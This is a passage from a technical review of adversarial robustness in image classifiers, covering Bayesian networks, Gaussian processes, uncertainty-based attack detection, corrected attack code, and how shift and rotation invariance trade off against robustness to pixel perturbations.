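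In the main test, an attack that had won a 2017 competition could change each pixel by at most 0.1 or 0.2. As a control, they added random noise of the same size. The table shows how often each one changed the label:

| Largest change per pixel | Bayesian, attack | Bayesian, noise | Ordinary, attack | Ordinary, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14% | 10% | 52% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 32% | 23% | 97% | 3% |

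The attack was only slightly more effective than noise against the Bayesian network, but far more effective against the ordinary one. The average entropy of the Bayesian network's predictions on attacked images rose from 0.47 to 0.59 as the allowed change grew from 0.1 to 0.2. For the ordinary network it fell from 0.45 to 0.03, so the larger attack made it confidently wrong. Plain noise changed the Bayesian network's label at least three times as often as the ordinary network's.

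The test was limited to three kinds of digit on a two-dimensional manifold, and Gal and Smith acknowledge that some images between the classes are ambiguous, which violates the first premise. The network was an ordinary convolutional one that wasn't guaranteed to be invariant to the dataset's transformations, so the experiment mainly tested the uncertainty condition. The success rates count every changed label, but the theorem concerns only confident predictions. The success rates also don't show how many valid images the model would reject at a given threshold.

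The biggest problem is that the attack drew a new network from the posterior for each gradient step, so each step targeted a single network, although the model's decision depends on the average of many. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) recommends attacking the averaged prediction directly, which reduced the accuracy of near-exact Bayesian neural networks to 0.57% on ordinary MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel.

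Gal and Smith's other experiments concern dropout, an approximation that takes much less computation and randomly switches off parts of the network at each prediction. They found "holes" far from the data where dropout gave low uncertainty but Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did not. They generated garbage images without gradients by searching the autoencoder's two-dimensional space for these holes. Of these images, 76% received a label with a probability above 0.9, compared with 60% for a gradient attack, but this was based on only 15 images.

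Combining four dropout networks filled some of the holes. On MNIST, it reduced the success rate of the competition-winning attack from 37% to 26% with changes of up to 0.1, and from 91% to 79% with changes of up to 0.175. In a test of using uncertainty to detect attacked photographs of cats and dogs, the chance that an attacked image got a higher uncertainty score than a clean one rose from 63% with one dropout network to 77% with five. Random scores would give 50%. Better approximations of the uncertainty therefore helped, but even the combined networks remained easy to attack.

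## Whether Bayesian networks and Gaussian processes resist attacks

Gal and Smith rely on a Bayesian model having high uncertainty when an attack pushes an input away from the data. Averaging over many functions might also protect a model more directly, by leaving the attacker no gradient to follow. In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020), Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues proved that the gradient vanishes in an idealised limit and reported that real Bayesian networks resisted two standard attacks. Feng and colleagues accepted the theory but traced the experimental results to errors in the attack code.

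### How gradients cancel in the average

The theorem is about data that lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the input space. Suppose every valid input has the form (x₁, 0), and the correct output is x₁, whose sign gives the class. The function

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + a x₂

is then correct on every valid input, whatever the number a is. With a = 20, moving the input (1, 0) to (1, −0.1) changes the output from 1 to −1. More data can't rule out this function, because x₂ is zero in every example.

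A Bayesian model averages over all the values of a that fit the data, and here every value fits. If the prior for a is symmetric around zero, 20 and −20 are equally likely, and the average output is x₁. The attacker then has to move x₁ from 1 to below 0, which also changes the true class. If the prior were centred on 20 instead, the average would be as fragile as the single function. Even with the zero-centred prior, an average of too few samples can be fragile. If a has a standard deviation of 20, an average of 100 sampled functions typically still has a slope of about 2 in the x₂ direction, so a change of 0.5 can bring the output to zero.

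Carbone and colleagues' argument for networks is similar. A very wide network trained on unlimited data has zero loss everywhere on the surface, so the loss has no slope along it. In directions leading off the surface, the slope can be anything. For each network with slope v at a point on the surface, another has slope −v there and the same outputs across the surface. This second network is the first plus a function that is zero on the surface, and a wide enough network can represent the sum. Both networks fit the data equally well, so a flat prior gives them the same posterior probability and their slopes cancel in the posterior average.

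Finding a partner for each network does not show that v and −v are equally common across the whole posterior. Bortolussi and colleagues describe this part of the earlier result as a conjecture. They prove that v and −v are equally common for Gaussian processes, and therefore for infinitely wide Bayesian networks, when the surface is flat.

They do this by differentiating the kernel, but the result also follows from a reflection argument. Their theorem covers kernels that depend only on the distance or the dot product between two inputs. Reflecting every input across a flat surface that passes through the origin and contains the training inputs changes neither quantity, and it leaves the training inputs where they are. The posterior distribution is therefore invariant under the reflection, so a function and its mirror image are equally likely. The mean of these functions is symmetric about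 the surface even though the individual functions are not, so if the mean is smooth, its slope across the surface is zero.

With the squared exponential kernel and data on the line x₂ = 0, the posterior mean is

m(x₁, x₂) = m(x₁, 0) exp(−x₂² / 2ℓ²).

Moving away from the line shrinks the posterior mean toward zero but never changes its sign. Functions sampled from the posterior still slope across the line, and the standard deviation of these slopes is 1/ℓ no matter how many examples we observe on the line.

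The full result needs five assumptions:

1. The network is infinitely wide.
2. The training data are plentiful enough for the loss to be zero along the surface. The cancellation across a flat surface holds for any number of examples.
3. The surface is flat. Bortolussi and colleagues expect approximate cancellation on curved surfaces, because with many kernels only nearby training points affect a prediction.
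4. The prior does not favour one side of the surface. Independent normal priors on the weights, centred on zero, are enough in the infinitely wide case.
5. The average is over the exact posterior.

The third assumption is restrictive because the flat surface has to contain the data from both classes. Suppose one class lies on the line x₂ = 0 and the other on x₂ = 0.3. No single line contains both, so the theorem does not cover the direction from one class to the other. With a lengthscale of 1 and the labels −1 at (0, 0) and 1 at (0, 0.3), the posterior mean at the first point rises toward the second at a rate of 6.5 per unit of distance. For a large image collection, the smallest flat surface that contains every image may span most of the dimensions of pixel space, so the theorem would cover few directions.

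A zero gradient at one point also doesn't guarantee robustness to norm-bounded perturbations. The function 1 − 100x₂² has zero slope at x₂ = 0 but is negative as soon as x₂ exceeds 0.1. An attack that starts from a random nearby point would find a useful gradient.

Bortolussi and colleagues checked the cancellation on a regression problem with data on the line x₁ = x₂. They trained networks with one hidden layer by gradient descent or with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the near-exact sampling method. The table gives the size of the slope across the line, averaged over 70 points on the line. The noise level is the standard deviation the Bayesian model assumes for the labels.

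| Hidden units | Bayesian, noise 0.4 | Bayesian, noise 0.1 | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.056 | 0.113 | 0.434 |
| 64 | 0.061 | 0.054 | 0.261 |
| 512 | 0.013 | 0.048 | 0.123 |

The slope along the line was between 1.2 and 1.6 in every case. Averaging clearly reduced the slope across the line, though the ordinary networks also improved with width. This supports the theorem in two dimensions, where the surface is flat.

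### Experiments on digits and clothing

Carbone and colleagues then tested Bayesian networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which has small images of clothing in ten classes. They sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) or approximated it with variational inference (VI), which fits a simpler distribution over the weights and takes much less compute. The attacks could change each pixel by 0.1. As a control, they moved every pixel up or down by 0.1 at random. The accuracies on 500 images were:

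| Data and method | Random change | One gradient step | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, VI | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, VI | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

In three of the four rows, random changes did more damage than either gradient attack. Carbone and colleagues took this as a sign that the gradients had vanished, as the theorem predicts. But the random changes were within the attacker's limits, so a competent attack should do at least as much damage. The table therefore shows that these two attacks failed, but not that the networks had few adversarial examples.

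They also compared more than 1,000 networks of different designs. The more accurate HMC networks were also more robust to the one-step attack, whereas the more accurate ordinary networks tended to be less robust.

Bortolussi and colleagues repeated the comparison with a smaller network and included ordinary training. Under projected gradient descent on MNIST, the HMC network had 86.4% accuracy, the VI network 50.8% and the ordinary network 33.4%. Without an attack, the HMC network was the least accurate, at 91.4% compared with 98.4% for the ordinary one. The ranking under attack was the same on Fashion-MNIST, where the attack changed the inputs by up to 0.05.

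The experiments also tested whether the protection was limited to gradient attacks, using an attack that only queries the model and estimates the gradient from differences in its output. This attack was also less effective against the Bayesian networks. The result is better evidence than another gradient attack would provide, but it is not conclusive, because this method can also fail when the output is so close to 0 or 1 that it barely changes.

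### Errors in the attacks

Feng and colleagues examined the published code and found three problems. The first was numerical. A softmax turns a network's scores into probabilities, and with two classes and a score of 200, the slope of the probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The attack then has no direction to follow, even if a small change to the image would flip the score. Dividing the score by 100 restores a slope of about 0.1, so they calculated their attacks on rescaled scores and then tested the altered images on the original network.

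The code also applied the softmax twice. If a network gives one of ten classes a probability of 1, a second softmax reduces that to 0.23 and gives each of the other classes 0.09. The attack therefore works on a distorted version of the model in which every prediction has low confidence.

The third problem was that the code averaged the gradients of the individual networks' losses, but the model's decision depends on their averaged prediction. Suppose two sampled networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01 to the right label. The gradient of the average loss weights the second network 90 times as heavily as the first, even though the second is already wrong. The gradient of the loss of the averaged prediction weights them equally.

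With these problems fixed, projected gradient descent reduced the accuracy of the HMC model on MNIST from the reported 97% to 2.2%, and that of the VI model from 93.8% to 0.1%. The re-test also allowed changes of 0.3 per pixel instead of the original 0.1, so these drops reflect both the corrections and a stronger attack. Another case suggests that the errors alone matter a great deal. Similar mistakes in later code gave an HMC network 40% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST under changes of 0.1, but Feng and colleagues put the correct figure at around 6%.

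They then trained their own networks, mostly convolutional, and attacked them with 40 gradient steps, changing inputs by up to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST. They tested dropout as well as HMC and VI.

| Method | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, attack | Fashion-MNIST, no attack | Fashion-MNIST, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.3% | 0.6% | 92.3% | 6.7% |
| Dropout | 99.4% | 0.5% | 93.0% | 5.4% |
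| VI | 99.2% | 0.6% | 92.6% | 5.5% |
| Ordinary | 99.3% | 1.1% | 92.3% | 8.0% |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was between 4.2% and 5.3% for the Bayesian networks and 4.7% for the ordinary network. HMC was too slow to include in this comparison.

An attack strong enough to break every model can hide differences between them, so it is important to test smaller perturbations too. Feng and colleagues tested a range of perturbation sizes and found no marked advantage for Bayesian networks at any of them, although robust accuracy varied a lot with the random seed and the training settings.

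Differences in network design do not explain the dispute, since the corrected attacks also broke the original models. Poor inference is harder to rule out. Feng and colleagues' HMC network had about 100,000 parameters, compared with 1.8 million in Carbone and colleagues' larger one, and the theorem assumes infinite width. Their appendix describes a short sampling run that kept 100 networks, which may have covered only a small part of the posterior. That run reached about 96% accuracy, so it may not be the one that produced the 99.3% in the table. A large network with a well-sampled posterior could still behave differently, but nobody has shown that it does.

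The belief that Bayesian networks are inherently robust has persisted. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) still lists them as less sensitive to adversarial attacks than classical networks. Other recent work tries to add robustness deliberately. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) replaces the usual loss in Bayes' rule with the loss under the worst perturbation, and reports that the resulting posterior is consistently more robust than the classical one. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) builds attacks into the training of variational inference (VI) networks and includes an attack by Feng and colleagues among its tests.

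Feng and colleagues argue that training a Bayesian network on attacked images, as several earlier methods do, is not standard Bayesian inference. The attacked images depend on the current weights, so the result does not approximate the posterior given the original data. This may not matter if the only goal is a robust classifier, but the network's uncertainty estimates lose their usual justification.

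### Gaussian processes under attack

A Gaussian process avoids approximate inference, at least for regression, but is hard to apply to large image collections. One compromise, used by Schwöbel and colleagues, is to use a Gaussian process only as the last layer of a deep network. *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness* (2017) reports that such hybrids appeared more robust to adversarial examples than ordinary networks.

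This protection fails if an attack changes an image of a 3 so that the network gives it the features of a typical 8. The Gaussian process then receives the same input as for a real 8 and predicts "8" with low variance. Schwöbel and colleagues found that jointly trained networks mapped all the training images of a class to almost the same features. This makes the failure plausible, since details that might expose the attack may be lost before the last layer.

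Waegemans (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Gaussian Processes*, replaced the trained network with the Gaussian process that corresponds to an infinitely wide convolutional network. On MNIST, this Gaussian process was more robust to the fast gradient sign method than an ordinary convolutional network, but took far more computation. The fast gradient sign method is a weak test because it takes only one step. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary convolutional network had 37% accuracy on MNIST after one attack step and 1.1% after 40.

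*Killing Four Birds with one Gaussian Process* (Grosse, Smith and Backes, 2021) uses the lengthscale ℓ to study how the shape of the decision function affects attacks. After a single observation f(1) = 1, the steepest slope of the posterior mean is 0.61/ℓ, or 0.61 for ℓ = 1 and 0.08 for ℓ = 8. Grosse and colleagues expected the flatter function produced by a long lengthscale to be more robust, since a larger perturbation is needed for the same change in output.

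They trained Gaussian process classifiers on six datasets, including malware, spam and pairs of digits, using two lengthscales for each task that gave similar accuracy. For telling 9s from 1s on MNIST, a lengthscale of 1 gave 98.3% accuracy and a lengthscale of 8 gave 99.5%. They created the attacks on other models, such as neural networks, and then applied them to the Gaussian processes, so that the attacks did not depend on either lengthscale.

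Contrary to expectation, Gaussian processes with a short lengthscale generally classified more of the attacked inputs correctly, especially when the attack was bounded in the l∞ norm. One-step attacks worked better against the flat functions that a long lengthscale produces, but highly optimised attacks worked better against the steep functions that a short lengthscale produces. Changing the lengthscale to stop one attack often made another succeed.

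Flatness alone doesn't make a classifier robust. If a Gaussian process is trained on two points, x = 1 with label 1 and x = −1 with label −1, its decision boundary is at zero for every lengthscale, by symmetry. The lengthscale changes the slope and the confidence between the points, and so how useful the gradient is to an attacker, but not the distance to the boundary. In larger datasets, the lengthscale can also move the boundary. The experiment used attacks from other models, so it measured how well those attacks transferred, not the smallest perturbation that would fool each classifier.

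Grosse and colleagues also argue that a fixed security guarantee conflicts with learning. They define a secure classifier as one that labels an input only if it is within distance ρ of a training example, where the true label cannot change, and rejects all other inputs. For a Gaussian process to behave this way, no input can covary with more than one training example. The covariance matrix of the training data is then the identity matrix, and each example affects only its own neighbourhood.

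Without that condition, evidence from several examples can add up. Suppose a model uses the squared exponential kernel with ℓ = 1 and accepts a label only if the posterior mean reaches 0.8. One example with label 1 at x = 1 gives a posterior mean of 0.61 at x = 0, so the model rejects that input. A second example with label 1 at x = −1 raises the mean to 1.07, and the model accepts the input, although the nearest example is still at distance 1.

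This shows that a model that generalises can be confident outside the safe regions, but not that it will be wrong there. An invariant kernel can also partly avoid the conflict. It can correlate an image with its shifted copies but not with unrelated images, so the model generalises within each orbit without combining evidence from different orbits.

### When the attacker knows about the uncertainty check

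A model that is easy to fool could still be safe if it were more uncertain about attacked images than clean ones. Feng and colleagues tested this on a set of images that was half clean and half attacked. They rejected the images the model was most uncertain about first, and averaged the accuracy on the rest over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. If the model gets every attacked image wrong, rejecting all the attacked images first scores 87.5%, rejecting at random scores 50%, and rejecting all the clean images first scores 12.5%.

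One attack was designed only to change the label, and another was designed to get past the check by also lowering the uncertainty. The first column shows results for a mixture of clean and randomly noisy images.

| Method | MNIST, noise | MNIST, attack on label | MNIST, attack on both | Fashion-MNIST, attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.95% | 63.2% | 60.2% | 41.3% |
| Dropout | 99.97% | 24.6% | 27.3% | 28.9% |
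| VI | 99.98% | 35.3% | 20.3% | 24.9% |

Dropout and VI models were more certain about attacked images than about clean ones, so rejecting uncertain images worked worse than rejecting images at random. This happened even when the attacker did not try to evade the check, because pushing an image far into the wrong class also makes the prediction confident. HMC did better, beating random rejection on MNIST, but it did worse than random on Fashion-MNIST.

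Feng and colleagues also re-examined a 2018 paper by Smith and Gal, which had reported that dropout's epistemic uncertainty could help detect attacked photographs of cats and dogs. Besides applying softmax twice, the paper's code had clipped the pixel values of the noisy control images to between 0 and 1, although they ranged from 0 to 255. This made the control images nearly identical to one another, and the network was very certain about them. After the corrections, detection was no better than chance.

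An attacker can also lower a network's uncertainty about inputs that belong to none of its classes. Feng and colleagues mixed digits with images of clothing and altered only the clothing images, to make networks trained on digits more certain about them. The score fell from about 84% to 47% for HMC and to between 15% and 20% for the approximate methods, which rejected most of the real digits first. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* reports a similar result for a VI network and images of letters, where raising the uncertainty of digits and lowering that of letters nearly removed the difference between the two. These networks therefore do not meet Gal and Smith's condition that uncertainty is high everywhere away from the data.

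Florian Tramèr showed in 2022 that one can convert a detector of adversarial examples into a robust classifier, though the conversion is too slow to use in practice. A claim to detect nearly all attacks is therefore about as strong as a claim to classify attacked images correctly, and deserves the same scrutiny. Uncertainty estimates do help with random noise and with unfamiliar, unaltered images, but none of the tested Bayesian networks reliably detected attacks of the usual perturbation sizes when the attacker knew about the check.

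## When invariance lowers robustness to small perturbations

In tests by Dumont and colleagues, rotation-equivariant networks gave almost no protection against attacks on individual pixels. Invariance sometimes makes such attacks easier. A classifier that must ignore an object's position can only use features that do not depend on position, and two classes may differ much less in those features.

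### The margin of a shift-invariant linear classifier

Singla and colleagues calculated how much invariance to circular shifts reduces a linear classifier's margin. The margin here is the full gap between the two classes, so a boundary in the middle of the gap is half the margin from the nearest image of each class.

In the example of the white dot and the black dot on a grey background, a linear classifier scores each image by w · x, where the weight vector w has length 1. A white dot at position i scores wᵢ, and a black dot there scores −wᵢ. If the classifier has to separate white dots from black dots in every position, the margin between the lowest white score and the highest black score is twice the smallest weight. With four pixels, the weights (0.8, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4) give a margin of 0.4, while four equal weights of 0.5 give a margin of 1. With d pixels, the squares of the weights add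 up to 1, so the smallest weight is at most 1/√d and the margin is at most 2/√d. If the dots never moved, the classifier could put all its weight on the dot's pixel and have a margin of 2.

On a 28 × 28 image, this margin is 0.071, so the boundary is only 0.036 from each image. An attacker can reach it by darkening every pixel of the white-dot image by 0.0013.

For other signals, we can average over the shifts. The average score of all d shifted copies of an image x is

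(Σ wᵢ)(Σ xᵢ) / d,

because each weight multiplies each pixel exactly once. Let x₂ be an image from the class with the higher scores and x₁ one from the other class. The lowest score among the shifts of x₂ is at most their average, and the highest among the shifts of x₁ is at least theirs. The weights of a vector of length 1 add up to at most √d, so

margin ≤ (sum of the pixels of x₂ − sum of the pixels of x₁) / √d.

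Equal weights reach this limit, so the best shift-invariant linear classifier uses only the mean brightness of an image. With many training images, its margin depends on the dimmest image of the brighter class and the brightest image of the dimmer class. It cannot separate (1, 0, 1, 0) from (1, 1, 0, 0), since both add up to 2.

Shift invariance reduces the margin less when the classes differ more in brightness. If we replace each dot with a uniform patch of m pixels, the ordinary margin is 2√m and the shift-invariant margin is 2m/√d, which is a fraction √(m/d) of the ordinary one. The margin is halved if the patch covers a quarter of the image, and unchanged if one image is completely white and the other completely black.

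### Why wide networks learn the same boundary

A shift-invariant classifier can also be nonlinear. For example, it could use the sign of the sum of the image's largest and smallest pixel values. This rule is exactly invariant to circular shifts, and it classifies both dots correctly. The smallest perturbation that takes the white dot to the decision boundary lowers the white pixel from 1 to 0.5 and another pixel from 0 to −0.5, a distance of 0.71 for any image size. That is about 20 times the distance for the linear classifier on a 784-pixel image. A shift-invariant classifier can therefore separate the two dots robustly, and whether a network does so depends on which invariant function it learns.

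Singla and colleagues answered it for very wide networks, using the neural tangent kernel. Their fully connected network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and no biases. Its kernel is

k(z, x) = (1/π) [2 z · x (π − φ) + ‖z‖ ‖x‖ sin φ],

where φ is the angle between z and x. The training set is a single image x with label 1 and its negative −x with label −1. By symmetry, the trained network's output at z is proportional to k(z, x) − k(z, −x). Replacing x with −x changes the angle to π − φ, which has the same sine, so the second terms cancel and the difference is 2 z · x. The output is therefore

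z · x / x · x,

which is linear. If x is the white dot, this is just the value of the pixel where the dot was, and the boundary is at a distance of 1.

The convolutional network has one convolutional layer with circular padding, followed by global average pooling. Its kernel averages k over all pairs of patches, one from each image. The same cancellation happens for every pair, and adding up the patches leaves

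(sum of the pixels of z) / (sum of the pixels of x).

For the white dot, the output is the sum of all the pixels, so the convolutional network has learned the best shift-invariant linear classifier, whose boundary is at a distance of 1/√d.

The proof assumes an infinitely wide network, a training set of one image x and its negative −x, and training that fits both labels exactly. It also assumes that the pixels of x do not sum to zero. If they did, the pooled kernel could not distinguish x from −x, so training could not separate them.

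Some of this also holds at finite width. A ReLU σ satisfies σ(a) − σ(−a) = a, so for any weights of this kind of pooled network, f(z) − f(−z) is a constant times the sum of the pixels of z. If the network outputs 1 for the white dot and −1 for the black one, the constant must be 2. A finite network can then differ from the infinite one only by a function that has the same value at z and −z for every image z.

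They also trained real networks on the two dots and searched for the smallest l2 perturbation that changed the label. Its size was close to 1 for the fully connected network and close to 1/√d for the convolutional one, as predicted. The altered images for the convolutional network looked the same as the originals. Those for the fully connected network looked plain grey, so it arguably had no adversarial examples here.

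### Shift consistency and robustness in trained networks

To test the idea on real data, Singla and colleagues trained eight networks on MNIST that differed only in their circular padding. Each had a single convolutional layer with 1,000 filters as large as the image. Without padding, a filter fits in only one position, which makes the network an ordinary fully connected one with 1,000 hidden units. With more padding, the filter slides across more positions, and the network becomes more consistent under shifts:

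| Circular padding | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 18.1% | 18.1% | 15.1% | 21.7% | 29.8% | 38.4% | 71.5% | 97.8% |

The more consistent networks were less robust to projected gradient descent in both the l2 and l∞ norms. This is their best evidence from real images, because the networks have the same number of weights and the same training data. But these networks become invariant by averaging over positions, so the experiment does not show whether networks that pool differently, such as by taking the maximum, would lose as much robustness.

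Other comparisons gave similar results. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, fully connected networks were about as accurate on clean images as fully shift-invariant convolutional networks but were more robust, especially to large perturbations. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, ResNets were much more accurate than fully connected networks on clean images but less accurate under strong attacks.

The comparison is less controlled for larger networks. On CIFAR-10, the consistency scores were 29% for a fully connected network, 35% for AlexNet and above 75% for five ResNets. The fully connected network and AlexNet started with lower accuracy but lost it more slowly as the attack grew stronger. On ImageNet, AlexNet was the least consistent and most robust of the convolutional networks. Two vision transformers, with scores of 78% and 84%, were more robust than two ResNets with scores of 87% and 88%.

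These networks differ in many other ways. AlexNet is older, shallower and less accurate than a ResNet, and low accuracy can reduce consistency, because a network with low confidence in its label is more likely to change it after a shift. Batch normalisation, a common way of rescaling a network's internal signals, might also explain AlexNet's greater robustness, since earlier work had linked it to adversarial vulnerability. Singla and colleagues checked this and found that AlexNet was also much more robust than VGG networks without batch normalisation. No similar check separates shift invariance from the other differences between transformers and ResNets, and Singla and colleagues describe its link to the transformers' robustness as a conjecture.

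The attacks were also fairly weak. On the smaller datasets, they used ten gradient steps from one random starting point. Feng and colleagues' tests of Bayesian networks showed how much the number of steps can matter, so some of the less invariant networks may have looked more robust than they were.

### When shift invariance raises robustness

Singla and colleagues then used artificial signals of 2,000 values each to look for the cause. In the first dataset, each class consisted of n random vectors, all at right angles to one another. In the second, the vectors were sine and cosine waves, with odd frequencies in one class and even frequencies in the other. The table gives the average l2 distance to the nearest adversarial example that the attack found.

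| Vectors and network | 50 per class | 100 per class | 200 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random, convolutional | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves, fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves, convolutional | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

The shift-invariant network was around three times less robust than the fully connected one on the random vectors, but two to three times more robust on the waves.

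The fully connected results are close to what a linear classifier would achieve. If 2n vectors of length 1 are at right angles to one another, the best linear boundary is 1/√(2n) away from each, which is 0.100, 0.071 and 0.050 for the three sizes. The distance falls as n grows because each extra vector adds a constraint on the boundary.

The two datasets respond differently to shifts. Shifting a sine wave gives

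sin(2πk(x + s)) = cos(2πks) sin(2πkx) + sin(2πks) cos(2πkx),

a mixture of the sine and cosine of the same frequency. Shifted odd waves therefore never leave the space of odd waves, which is at right angles to the space of even waves. The shifted copies of a single random vector, by contrast, span all 2,000 dimensions, so the copies of both classes spread through the same space.

Singla and colleagues tentatively conclude that shift invariance reduces robustness by increasing the dimension of the data and thereby shrinking the linear margin. They tested the role of the margin with a third dataset, in which all vectors of a class shared a component of adjustable size p. For a fully connected network with p = 0, raising the dimension by going from 50 to 200 vectors per class reduced the average distance from 0.106 to 0.060. With p = 0.3, which kept the classes well separated, the distance only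 fell from 0.181 to 0.170.

However, the linear margin can't explain the convolutional network's success on the waves. The waves all have mean zero, so by the paper's theorem, no shift-invariant linear classifier can separate the two classes. The network must have learned a non-linear feature. One candidate is the total strength of the odd frequencies minus that of the even ones, which shifts don't change. An attacker who starts from an odd wave of length 1 would have to move it by 0.71 to make the two strengths equal, regardless of how many waves there are. The trained network was less robust than that, but its robustness did not decline steadily as n grew.

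The effect of invariance thus depends on how widely the invariant features separate the classes, compared with the features the network would otherwise use. For the dots, the best feature is a pixel in a known place. An invariant network cannot use it, and averaging leaves only a small difference in brightness. For the waves, an invariant feature separates the classes widely, but a fully connected network does not learn it because it fits each training vector separately. The concentric spheres also have such a feature, since distance from the origin is invariant to rotation and separates the two classes perfectly.

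### Robustness to rotations and to pixel noise

Singla and colleagues' theorem concerns networks that are invariant by design. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) constructed a task on which a classifier, however it is trained, nearly always fails against either rotations or pixel noise.

In their task, the label y is 1 or −1. One pixel is a strong clue, normally distributed around y with standard deviation 1/α. The other d pixels are weak clues, each normally distributed around yα/√d with standard deviation 1. For example, with α = 2 and d = 10,000, each weak pixel has a mean of only 0.02 when the label is 1. A classifier can use the sign of the strong pixel or the sign of the sum of the weak ones. In this example, both methods are right 97.7% of the time.

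An attacker who can change every pixel by 0.04 can shift the weak pixels' mean from 0.02 to −0.02, which reduces the accuracy of their sum to 2.3%. The strong pixel is barely affected, with an accuracy of 97.3%. A spatial attacker has the opposite effect. Tramèr and Boneh represent a small rotation or shift as moving the strong pixel to one of N positions, where N is 49 for shifts of up to 3 pixels each way. The sum of the weak pixels is unaffected if the classifier ignores those positions. But a classifier that uses the strong pixel's usual position now gets a weak pixel, whose sign is right barely half the time.

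An invariant classifier could add up all 49 pixels, so that the position of the strong pixel doesn't matter. As with the white dot, this dilutes a signal that was easy to read in a known position, because the sum also includes the 48 weak pixels. In the example, the sum has a mean of 1.96 and a standard deviation of 6.9, so its sign is right only 61% of the time. Changing each pixel by 0.04 lowers the mean to zero.

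Their theorem shows that every classifier's error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is at least ½ − O(1/√N). A classifier that always gives the same label has an error rate of ½ under both attacks, so for large N no classifier does much better than that on average.

The effect was less extreme on real images. When they trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against both kinds of attack, the error was usually 5 to 10 percentage points higher than for networks trained against one kind. They also note that results on simple distributions like the one in their task are not necessarily evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. Robustness to each attack separately may still not be enough. They proved that, on their task, an attacker who combines a weaker rotation with weaker noise can fool a linear classifier more often than one who can choose either attack at full strength,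 and they found that trained networks also had this weakness.

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, study random rotations and shifts, which are closer to what a deployed network meets by accident. Their theorem uses a similar task, but the strong clue is the centre pixel, which a rotation leaves in place, while the weak pixels change places. The centre pixel matches the label with probability p. Let S be a classifier's accuracy on randomly rotated inputs and A its accuracy under the worst l∞ perturbation of size 4/√d. They proved that

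A ≤ 1 − S (1 − p) / p.

If p is 0.6, a classifier that is right on 97% of rotated inputs has at most 35% accuracy under attack. To reach 97%, it must use the weak pixels, which the attacker can reverse.

This is a trade-off between robustness and accuracy on rotated inputs, not between robustness and invariance. A classifier that uses only the centre pixel is invariant to rotation, and no perturbation of the allowed size changes its label. However, it is right only 60% of the time, with or without an attack. These figures meet the theorem's limit exactly.

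Kamath and colleagues also point out that if a network is exactly invariant, rotated images are no easier to attack than upright ones. Transformations such as flips and quarter-turns only rearrange the pixels, so they do not change the l∞ size of a perturbation. Any attack on the upright image can therefore be rotated with it to give an attack of the same size on the rotated image. This does not determine how large the smallest successful attack is.

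They trained networks on images rotated by random angles, with a maximum of 30, 60 and so on up to 180 degrees. As the maximum grew, the networks kept their label for more rotated images, but projected gradient descent changed the label of more images. Training against larger l∞ perturbations also made the networks less consistent under rotation. They found both trends for rotations and shifts, in ordinary and rotation-equivariant networks, and on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a small version of ImageNet.

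Their *Supplementary Material* gives figures for VGG16 networks trained against l∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, with and without random rotations of up to 180 degrees. The attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255, or about 0.031.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Randomly rotated images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked images, no rotation | 79.6% | 32.5% | 45.1% |
| Attacked images, random rotation | 54.3% | 53.9% | 33.1% |

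Adding rotations lowered accuracy under attack by 12 points and ordinary accuracy by 25 points, so accuracy under attack rose from 57% to 61% of ordinary accuracy. The network became worse at the task as a whole, perhaps because a network of fixed size had to learn every object at every angle. The main experiments are less affected by this problem because they count how often an attack changes the network's label, whether or not that label was right.

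Lengthening the attack to 100 steps lowered the two figures in the last column only to 43.3% and 32.7%, so the ranking is not caused by a weak attack.

A network that first learned to handle rotations and then trained on attacked images lost much of what it had learned about rotations, and one trained in the reverse order lost much of its robustness to attacks. Kamath and colleagues then rotated each training image at random, attacked the rotated image, and gradually made both changes larger. This balanced robustness to rotations and attacks better than the other training schedules they tried, but it did not remove the trade-off.

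### Equivariant layers without adversarial training

By contrast, *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (Wang, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) reports that rotation- and scale-equivariant layers make networks considerably more robust to pixel attacks, even without training on attacked images.

Their theory uses the difference g(x) between the score of the predicted class and that of another class. If g changes by at most L per unit of distance near x, no perturbation smaller than g(x)/L can change the prediction to the other class. For instance, if g(x) is 2 and L is 4, the perturbation must have a size of at least 0.5. L is hard to calculate for a deep network, so they estimate it from the network's gradients with a method called CLEVER.

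They proved that in an equivariant network, the gradient of g has the same length at an image and at all its rotated copies, so the estimated radius is also the same for all of them. That radius can still be small. In the convolutional network for the two dots, the gradient has the same length at every shifted copy of the white dot, but the boundary is only 1/√d away.

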